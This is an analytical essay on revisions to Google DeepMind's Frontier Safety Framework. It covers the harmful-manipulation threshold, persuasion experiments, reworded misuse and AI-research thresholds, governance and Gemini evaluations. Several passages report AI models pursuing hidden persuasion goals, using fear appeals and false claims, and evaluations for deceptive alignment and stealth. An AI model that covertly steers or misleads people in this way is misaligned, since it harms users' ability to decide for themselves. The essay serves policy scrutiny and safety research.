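In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the two kinds of misuse its release rules already covered, weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level when it is manipulative enough that talking to it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among its users, in high-stakes settings that DeepMind has "identified", and when this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale".

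DeepMind marked the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk was "nascent", and said it might change the threshold substantially. The misalignment levels in the same version were only illustrative, but a model that reached the manipulation level needed an approved safety case before any external release.

### What the definition requires

"Systematically" excludes isolated successes. A chatbot that talks one vulnerable user into something terrible has done serious harm, but it doesn't reach the level unless it can do this reliably. "Substantially" sets a minimum size for the change, although DeepMind gives no number. The model has to change behaviour as well as belief, so changing people's survey answers would not be enough.

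The framework does not list the "identified" high-stakes settings. DeepMind's later experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health, which gives some idea of which settings it meant.

Because the level refers to interactions, it covers only models that interact directly with their targets. On a natural reading, it leaves out a model that a propagandist uses to write thousands of fake posts, because the people who read the posts never interact with the model.

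The last part of the definition is the hardest to apply. "Additional" harm is measured against a world without generative AI, where a campaign would have to rely on advertisements and human persuaders. A model that is only as persuasive as those might still add harm because it costs less. "Expected" harm takes probability into account, so a small chance of a catastrophe could count. But DeepMind does not say how much harm is severe. An experiment can show how much a model changes people's opinions, but someone then has to judge what would happen to a society if the model did this to millions of people.

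### DeepMind's earlier research

According to Flynn and colleagues, the new level "builds on and operationalizes" DeepMind's research into how manipulation works. Some of that research predates the framework. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, lists persuasion and deception among the dangerous capabilities that Google tested, using one-to-one conversations between models and people.

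*Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a family of smaller models whose weights Google publishes, gives more detail about tests of this kind:

- In Charm Offensive, 100 people talked to a model and said whether they found it funny, for example.
- In Hidden Agenda, people thought they were using a chatbot designed to help them learn, while the model tried to get them to click a link, find information or run code.
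- In Money Talks, the model tried to persuade people to donate to charity.
- In Web of Lies, the researchers measured whether 100 people changed their beliefs after talking to a model.

Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43 per cent of participants to click the link, but only 4 per cent to find the information and 4 per cent to run the code. Gemma 2 was significantly worse than a human persuader at convincing people of a wrong answer. Results like these would have been a fair reason to leave persuasion out of version 1.0, but DeepMind did not give that reason. The Gemma report, published three months after version 1.0, says persuasion can "enable and worsen many other kinds of risks", so DeepMind may have seen it mainly as a contributor to other dangers.

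The research on mechanisms that Flynn and colleagues mention is probably by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), whose *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. They admitted that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because many conversations contain both.

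They also explained why generative AI might be more dangerous than older forms of persuasion. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long relationship it can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. Nobody reviews most of these conversations.

DeepMind's definition reflects this work's emphasis on interactions but is otherwise quite different. El-Sayed and colleagues focused on the process of manipulation, which they considered wrong in itself, even when it fails. The framework's threshold depends on the outcome, and the 2024 definitions don't explain how to recognise an outcome of severe scale. El-Sayed and colleagues also included text that a person copies from a model to persuade someone else, which the threshold seems to exclude.

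The paper appeared in April 2024, a month before version 1.0, so it cannot explain why DeepMind waited until September 2025 to add the level. In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported assessments under the framework in four areas, which did not include manipulation. DeepMind may have become better able to test for manipulation by September. A company representative told Axios that it had developed "a new suite of evaluations" for this capability. Regulation could also explain the timing, since a voluntary EU code of practice that covers harmful manipulation dates from 2025.

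DeepMind's account of where the concept came from is therefore believable. It is more specific than the reasons DeepMind gave for most other changes, because it refers to research that outsiders can read. But DeepMind published no experimental results alongside the new threshold, and did not fully describe its experiments until six months later.

### The Gemini 3 Pro experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their views in a particular direction.

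The researchers either told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants made choices they believed were real, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the investment funds and the supplements.

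Gemini was most effective in finance, where it changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus on their chosen investment strategy. It also beat the cards on most measures in public policy. Its results were weaker in health. It got more people to switch sides than the cards did when it had manipulative instructions, but without them it was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. The cards were unusually persuasive in health, and participants found Gemini repetitive on the subject.

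An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate people, and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Yet the instructions to manipulate usually made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. These were simple correlations, however, and the researchers recalculated them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

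It is hard to base a threshold on manipulation when the available measures don't isolate it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presented Akbulut and colleagues' findings as evidence about AI's ability to alter thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". But Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy", because it counts people who changed their minds for good reasons as well as people the model tricked. If a model told to be honest is about as effective as one told to manipulate, a test of outcomes mostly measures persuasion. Counting manipulative techniques doesn't solve the problem, because a model can use them often and have little effect.

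The experiments also show why DeepMind would struggle to set an alert threshold. A developer can test a model's knowledge of chemistry with a fixed set of questions, but a convincing test of manipulation needs many people because it has to measure how the model affects them. Simulated users are a doubtful substitute, since the model used manipulative techniques more often in the researchers' artificial conversations than with real people.

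Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Results in one of the three subjects did not predict results in the others well, and 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference. Scientists also cannot ethically cause severe harm to find out whether a model is capable of it, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small changes with no real victims.

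The choice of statistic also affects how large an effect looks. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an independent study of chatbots that secretly steered people who had asked for everyday advice, included 115 people who talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points, counting movement in either direction, but the standardised effect was 0.167, which psychologists would usually call small.

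### AI against expert persuaders

DeepMind's threshold concerns harm beyond what people could do without generative AI, so a comparison with skilled human persuaders is more relevant than a comparison with cards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford.

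In the first three experiments, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers measured how much participants' agreement changed on a scale of 0 to 100, and compared this with the change after a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
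|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

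The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was. Accuracy seemed to matter little. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to.

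These findings complicate the distinction El-Sayed and colleagues drew between rational persuasion and manipulation. The researchers had told the models to persuade by giving information, which sounds like rational persuasion, but some of the information was wrong and the listener could rarely tell. A model might therefore mislead many people without using any of the techniques that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

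The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After talking to an AI model or a canvasser, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

This is strong evidence for the first part of DeepMind's definition. The AI's advantage held on all ten policy questions, and in the first two experiments the researchers estimated that no individual human persuader was more effective than the AI was on average. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups. Current models can systematically change opinions through text, and persuading nearly half of opponents to change sides is a substantial effect by most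 standards.

The evidence for severe harm is much weaker, partly because most of the effect did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They could also no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

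If a hostile government got one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, and 2 per cent of those people changed their vote as a result, it would change one vote in every 1,000, which would matter only in a very close election. Repeated conversations might do much more, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects add up. Their participants were also paid, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A propagandist would find it hard to hold strangers' attention for that long. This would be easier with a popular chatbot that people already consult every day, so the danger may depend more on who controls such products than on how persuasive a model is in one conversation.

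### Slow harm and modest security

DeepMind recommended only SL2 at this threshold, citing the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself against large-scale misuse.

The follow-up results support the first point. If most of a conversation's effect disappears within months, a manipulator has to keep persuading people, which gives platforms and governments time to notice. The limits that Hackenburg and colleagues placed on the AI also suggest a possible defence. A messaging service that restricted the length and speed of replies from unverified accounts might remove much of an AI's advantage in each conversation, though the AI could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

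Other defences look less promising. People were bad at spotting false claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Slow harm can also be harder to detect than sudden harm because there may be no single event to investigate.

The argument is weakest when applied to theft. Society may have time to respond to a slow-moving campaign, but by the time the campaign becomes visible, nobody can recover the stolen weights. DeepMind's argument about weapons, that the likely users are bad at stealing weights, doesn't work here either, because governments that run influence operations often have skilled hackers. Even Security Level 2+, DeepMind's current recommendation, isn't designed to stop a determined state.

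### OpenAI's opposite decision

Five months before DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A beta version had listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

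A risk has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI did not say which ones persuasion failed to meet, but the later experiments help show where the difficulty lies.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from the capability to severe harm | Easy to describe, for instance through incitement to violence, but hard to demonstrate |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Tests measure changes of opinion, whose link to severe harm is unknown |
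| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible in extreme cases, though a manipulated election might not qualify |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably met, since AI can outperform experts in many conversations at once |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Usually not met, though people cannot easily reverse a war or an election |

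In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that the last criterion was the only technical explanation he could find. He accepted that it makes some sense to leave out harms that society can deal with after they begin, but he objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it had started.

OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe similarly suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk category.

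The restrictions still give users some protection, but they do not require OpenAI to test a model's persuasiveness before release or to hold back a model that is too persuasive. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of "research categories", which covers risks that need more study but do not yet meet its criteria. DeepMind also thought the subject immature, but included it with a warning that the threshold might change.

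DeepMind and OpenAI differed less in how they described the risk than in what they decided to do about it. DeepMind expected manipulation to cause harm slowly and thought society could defend itself, which nearly amounts to saying that the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Under OpenAI's rules, a view like this was a reason to leave the risk out. DeepMind had published no comparable test for including a risk, and used this view as a reason for lighter security. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a safety framework should cover.

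Neither company cited an experiment linking persuasive models to severe harm, and the largest studies of the question came out after both had decided. Those studies strengthen DeepMind's case that the capability is real, but its effects fade quickly, which gives some support to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI said it had "learned a great deal" from its own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. DeepMind said much the same five months later when it announced the opposite change.

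## Changes DeepMind did not explain

In version 3.0, DeepMind reworded all its older thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and removed one of them. Flynn and colleagues listed harmful manipulation as the first update in their announcement and covered these other changes in one sentence, writing that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance". DeepMind had also reworded its thresholds in February 2025, and did not mention this among the three key updates it announced then.

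DeepMind left the critical levels' definitions alone in April 2026, so the last column of this table covers both recent versions.

| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, less capable users | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | Gives a "low-resourced actor" a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
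| Weapons, experts | "significantly enabling an expert (i.e. PhD or above) to develop novel biothreats" | None | None |
| Cyber autonomy | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on poorly defended organisations | "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks on such organisations | None |
| Cyber uplift | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
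| Accelerating AI research | "Could significantly accelerate AI research", for example by tripling algorithmic progress | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially "from historical rates" |
| Automating AI research | The whole process, "at a fraction of human labor costs" | The whole process, "at a competitive cost" | The work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

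### Weapons

In version 2.0, DeepMind extended its biological threshold for non-experts to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as planned. It also dropped the threshold for models that help experts develop new biological threats, a change it had not publicly said it was planning.

DeepMind may have thought the expert threshold was redundant. A general-purpose model that can help a scientist design a new pathogen can probably also help an amateur with a known one, so it would reach the remaining amateur threshold first. But this would not be true of a specialised model that only a trained biologist could use. Removing the expert threshold also made SL2 easier to justify, because DeepMind's argument that the likely users would be bad at stealing a model would not apply to experts, some of whom work for governments.

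Other developers kept a similar threshold. METR quotes OpenAI's threshold for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and Anthropic's for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. DeepMind has published nothing that shows whether it found its own expert threshold unnecessary, too hard to test or too demanding.

The September 2025 wording is broader in one way, because it covers people with medium resources as well as those with low resources. It is also vaguer, because harm "at severe scale" is harder to recognise than a mass-casualty event, and DeepMind does not include the reference scenarios in the framework.

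### Cyberattacks

The threshold of a tenfold cost reduction lasted less than eight months. An obvious weakness was that cost is only a rough guide to harm. A tenfold cut could be disastrous if the price of an attack is holding back thousands of criminals, but it may change very little if they lack a motive. DeepMind never explained why it chose ten instead of five or 20.

The old figure also depended on a comparison with AI tools from 2024. Suppose a severe attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $500,000 with the 2024 tools and $80,000 with a new model. The new model cuts the cost to about a sixth of the cost with the 2024 tools, which falls short of the threshold in version 2.0. But it cuts the cost to less than a twelfth of the cost without generative AI. DeepMind has used this second comparison for all its misuse thresholds since version 3.0, so some models might reach the cyber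 threshold sooner than before.

The text does not show whether they would. Uplift is "sufficient" if it leads to severe additional harm, and judging that requires estimating how many people would use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers the company's assessment of that model under the framework, describes how it makes such estimates for weapons. The company drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them as a rough indication of which scenarios matter most.

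The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging. The forum's members are AI developers with their own frameworks, so they have experience with the problem but also an interest in flexible rules.

The best evidence for an innocent explanation is that DeepMind's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all now refer to additional expected harm at severe scale. This looks more like a general redesign than an attempt to accommodate one model with strong hacking skills. But DeepMind could have redesigned its thresholds around harm and still kept a tenfold cut in cost as an example of uplift that would normally be sufficient. Regulation also doesn't easily explain why DeepMind removed every figure, since the EU's code of practice, which METR quotes, asks companies to define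 levels of risk that "are measurable".

Without a figure, outsiders have little basis for disputing a result. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, says the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not "the levels of uplift required" for the critical level. Under version 2.0, a security researcher who disagreed could have estimated the cost of an attack with and without the model, but now the researcher would first have to guess what level Google required.

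The removal of the cyber autonomy threshold in September 2025 is harder to justify. DeepMind gave no reason for it, although it had explained in a footnote why it dropped the separate Autonomy domain that February. One possible reason, suggested by Flynn and colleagues' remark about critical threats, is that attacks on poorly defended organisations are individually less serious than attacks on a power grid. DeepMind may also have expected the other cyber threshold to cover these less serious attacks when they add up to severe harm.

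If a model let criminals extort $50,000 from each of 20,000 small businesses, the losses would total $1 billion. Version 2.0 would not have counted this campaign as high-impact, because it defined high-impact attacks as those on well-defended organisations or with large-scale effects on critical infrastructure. DeepMind removed that definition too, so it is unclear whether the campaign would count now.

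If DeepMind dropped the threshold because the harm was serious but not severe, the tracked levels it introduced in April 2026 would have been a natural place for it. DeepMind created tracked levels for weapons and stealth but none for cyberattacks, and wrote only that it might add more as its analysis of threats developed. It had twice listed this capability among those that could lead to severe harm, and it has not explained the change.

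### Accelerating AI research

The example in version 1.0 was a tripling of algorithmic progress, meaning the rate at which researchers find better methods. In version 2.0 it was a doubling of overall AI progress. The two are equivalent if half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, because tripling the first half alone doubles the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). The version 2.0 example is more useful because it measures how quickly more capable systems arrive, whatever the cause.

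In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the "2x" figure and replaced the years 2020 to 2024 with "historical rates". Researchers have no agreed unit of AI progress, so DeepMind may have decided that "2x" suggested more precision than it could deliver. It is harder to see why it removed the dates. If progress ran at a rate of 1 until the end of 2024, 1.5 in the next two years and 2.2 in 2027, the 2027 rate would be more than double the 2020–2024 rate but less than 50% above the rate of the previous two years. A company that always compares the present with the recent past could therefore go through a very large acceleration without ever calling it substantial.

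DeepMind also shortened "can or has been used" to "has been used", which matters more. A model that could double the pace of AI research, but that Google's staff have only tested, would fit the old wording but not the new.

Under version 2.0, this model reaches the threshold in January because it can be used to double the pace of progress, so DeepMind's recommendation of SL3 security applies immediately. Under version 3.0, the model has not reached the threshold in January, because nobody has used it to speed anything up. If Google gives the model to its research teams in February and the pace of progress has doubled by August, the model reaches the threshold in August.

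Version 3.0 introduced a safety case review that must take place before large-scale internal deployment. Read literally, though, the framework also sets a threshold that a model can reach only after Google has deployed it internally on that scale. The problem remains in version 3.1, where the review applies to high-risk internal deployments.

The alert threshold could reduce the delay. If test scores suggested in January that the model was close to the critical level, DeepMind would have to draw up a response plan, and it could choose to write the safety case early. But DeepMind said in version 3.0 that it might base this alert on its own progress in speeding up research instead of on test scores. That evidence, too, would appear only after people had started using the model.

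Under the new wording, the weights would also be protected too late, because someone who stole the model before it had been used in the way described would get the same capability as someone who stole it afterward. The wording also doesn't fit DeepMind's definition of a critical level as the minimal "set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm, since whether a model has been used for something is not one of its capabilities.

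DeepMind does explain why it relies on its own experience. Other groups might work harder than DeepMind's testers to get dangerous biological or hacking advice out of a model, so tests for those capabilities have to be cautious. But DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If a model can speed up that research, Google's staff will probably find out first, and a measured speed-up is better evidence than a benchmark score.

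This is a good argument for including "has been used" in the definition, but the definition already included those words. The argument doesn't explain why DeepMind removed "can". DeepMind kept "can" for full automation of AI research, so it evidently still thinks it can judge some research capabilities in advance. On this point, the published evidence supports the critics, because the change delays the protections and DeepMind's stated reason does not require it.

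By contrast, DeepMind's unexplained changes to the automation threshold lowered it and made it more specific. Version 1.0 required a model to do the work at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Since version 2.0, a model that fully replaced researchers at the same cost would also qualify. Version 3.0 added a reference to teams at Google, which gives DeepMind something concrete to compare a model with.

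### The testing schedule

In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a way of comparing models trained by different methods. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Google DeepMind combined these factors with progress in algorithms into a single figure. For example, if a company uses three times as much computing power and a new method makes each unit twice as effective, effective compute grows sixfold.

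DeepMind estimated that this corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The estimate fits a common rule of thumb that the computing power needed for training is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. If computing power increases sixfold and model size and data grow equally, each grows by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4.

The interval also determined how early the tests had to give a warning. DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would pass them before it was within a sixfold increase of a critical level. If a model would reach that level at 60 units of effective compute, it has to start passing the tests by 10 units. If it fails at 9 units, the next test is due at 54, where it passes while still below the critical level.

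In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It still said that the alert should come before a model could reach a critical level between two rounds of tests, but no longer said how far apart the rounds would be, so outsiders could not tell how large the safety buffer was. Since version 3.0, DeepMind has tied its assessments to a model's first external release and to later versions with materially greater capabilities.

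There are sensible reasons to abandon the old schedule. Effective compute works best for the initial phase of training, when developers increase a model's size and data in predictable ways. But much of the progress since 2024 has come from later training in reasoning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. In version 3.1, DeepMind added this extra computing to the factors it considers in its tests, which suggests that it had noticed the problem. A rule based on releases also fits how a company decides whether to launch a product.

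The old schedule was also hard to check because Google does not routinely publish the effective compute of its models. Releases are public, so outsiders can ask for the assessment that should have come before each one. In 2024, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* noted that DeepMind had said nothing about testing models after release. Version 3.0 partly fixed this by covering updated versions of a model until Google retires it or deploys a more capable one.

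The old schedule applied whether or not Google planned to release a model. If a training run increased effective compute a hundredfold, the schedule would have called for tests at about six and 36 times the starting level, before the run finished. DeepMind now says it carries out parts of its assessment "at various moments" during development, and it may run ordinary capability tests when a phase of training ends. It sets no date for the full tests on a model that only its own staff use. Such a model could spend months helping with AI research or security work before its first external release.

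The published evidence supports DeepMind's decision to stop using effective compute to schedule evaluations. But it gives no reason to leave internal models without a schedule, since DeepMind could have set the interval in months.

### Named councils and outside reviewers

| Version | Who reviews DeepMind's decisions | Outside organisations thanked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nobody named | METR |
| 2.0 | Bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council | Apollo Research, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Center for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, METR, Redwood Research, UK AI Safety Institute |
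| 3.0 | "The appropriate governance function" | None |
| 3.1 | The same, with a paragraph on internal governance | None |

In version 2.0, DeepMind introduced the three councils with "such as" and joined their names with "and/or", so it did not commit to using any particular one. It also did not say who sat on them or which could block a release. It gave a definite task only to the AGI Safety Council, which would periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

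That was still useful, because a journalist or a member of parliament could ask whether the council had carried out the review and what it had found. Since September 2025, they have had no named body to ask. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly allocated responsibilities, but does not say to whom. The change log presents that passage as a description of the structure.

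*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the new version refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". If responsibility has moved to the parent company, DeepMind's own councils may no longer make the decisions, and a public document that names them would be out of date. Frequent company reorganisations could also make the names out of date. But version 2.0 already applied to Google's models and included a Google council, so DeepMind had a way to describe shared responsibility. Its published documents do not show whether the councils lost their role or are just no longer mentioned.

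In version 2.0, when a model reached an alert threshold, the appropriate bodies had to review and approve DeepMind's response plan. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 still call for a plan but don't say that anyone has to approve it. The approvals they do mention come later, before deployment. For a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, version 2.0 would have required senior approval of the plan, while the current version doesn't say whether approval is needed.

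At the same time, DeepMind strengthened another part of its oversight by replacing the AGI Safety Council's periodic review with one held at least once a year. In version 3.0 it promised that every year it would update the framework, but in version 3.1 it promised only to review it. That is reasonable, since a review might find nothing to change.

DeepMind removed the acknowledgements entirely, including the names of the outside organisations and of the staff who developed the framework. It may simply have adopted a more formal style. The acknowledgements did not show how much influence the seven organisations and "several independent researchers" had, and an organisation could give input on a draft without endorsing the result. GovAI, for example, was among those thanked for version 2.0, and one of its researchers later publicly criticised version 3.1.

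DeepMind has not said whom it consulted for the two versions after 2.0. The consultation may well have continued, since Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 built on "ongoing collaborations with experts across industry, academia and government". But DeepMind credits collaboration as one of the main sources of what it has learned, and without names a reader cannot ask the experts what they advised. Version 2.0 named METR and Redwood Research, so a reader could ask either of them and compare the answer with the text.

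## What testing Gemini models under the framework showed

DeepMind said that experience had helped shape its revisions, and the main experience it named was testing Gemini models. No Gemini model had triggered an early warning for cyberattacks or weapons before version 2.0 came out in February 2025, but two had by the time version 3.0 came out that September. If a test result changed the rules, the change is therefore most likely to appear in version 3.0.

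| Model | Version applied | Alert thresholds reached | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.0 | None for cyber or weapons | No result linked to a change in the framework |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.0 | Cyber | No critical level reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2.0 | Cyber and weapons | Could not rule out the critical level for weapons at first, but later did |
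| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.0 | Cyber | No critical level reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3.0 | Cyber | Critical level for cyber not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 3.1 | Cyber and biological levels in question | Could not rule out that the model was approaching them |

### Gemini 2.0 and the first nine months

DeepMind had less than nine months to learn from version 1.0 before replacing it. When it described that experience, it named only one model, Gemini 2.0, and gave no scores.

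Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares newer models with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro on a set of hacking challenges. DeepMind gave the older models 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. It later gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts and Gemini 3 Pro 75.

The number of attempts greatly affects what a test can detect. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 33 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, but an 87 per cent chance in 100. A developer that stops at 20 will usually miss an ability that a patient attacker could use. DeepMind said it had increased the number of attempts to get a better signal on difficult tasks where success is rare.

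That lesson came from experience, but it concerns how to run a test and doesn't explain the new security levels, the safety-case procedure or the end of the Autonomy domain. Outsiders also have little evidence to work from. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest Gemini 2.0 Flash card to 15 April 2025, ten weeks after version 2.0 of the framework, and lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model.

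### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late documentation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) found a week later that Google still had not published the report, and noted that the company had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments.

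Google had published the card by 17 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after its release* that an expert on AI governance had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In August, a group of British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied.

The dispute was about publishing the test results. Google maintained that it had done the testing on time, but people were using the model for about three weeks before outsiders had any results to examine.

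Google assessed the model for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment, and concluded that it had not reached a critical level in any of them, but the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hardest challenges in DeepMind's hacking benchmark.

For deceptive alignment, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and seven of situational awareness. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what leading developers test, credited the company with a high level of detail and with releasing the tests for others to use. It also noted that the tests measured what a model could do, not what it tended to do.

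The release also exposed a weakness in version 2.0, which required approval of a safety case only before general availability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a later edition of the model card, calls the March version "Experimental" and the May version "Preview". The public could use both, but Google could argue that neither was generally available. If the March version had reached a critical level for misuse, the approval rule might not have applied to it.

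### Deep Think and the first doubtful case

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and weapons. Its model card is dated 1 August 2025, when Google was offering the model to subscribers of its most expensive plan.

Google DeepMind later wrote that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for weapons. Further analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". The company did not describe this analysis or say when it finished.

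DeepMind's policy in such cases is to record that it cannot rule out the critical level and to "mitigate accordingly". This is sensible, because a developer that waited for proof of danger would act too late. But the account of Deep Think mentions no safety case. DeepMind may have prepared one without publishing it, or it may have decided that version 2.0 did not require one for a model restricted to a paid plan. Outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule governed the release.

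### What Gemini 3 Pro could do

Two months after publishing version 3.0 of the framework, DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro under it. The resulting report is much more detailed than DeepMind's accounts of earlier models.

| Domain | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Knowledge questions, expert red-teaming and outside testers | Below the alert threshold |
| Cyber | 12 hard challenges on individual skills, and 13 simulated attacks from start to finish | Solved 11 of the 12 and none of the 13; above the alert threshold |
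| Harmful manipulation | A study with 610 participants | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research | Five research tasks | Substantially below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | 11 situational awareness challenges and four stealth challenges | Solved three and one |

The cyber score nearly doubled in one generation. Little room remained for higher scores on the hard challenges, so DeepMind could no longer use them to tell how close a model was to the critical level. The company had expected this and commissioned a second set, in which a model must complete several stages of an attack in a row. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13, which was DeepMind's main evidence that the model remained below the critical level.

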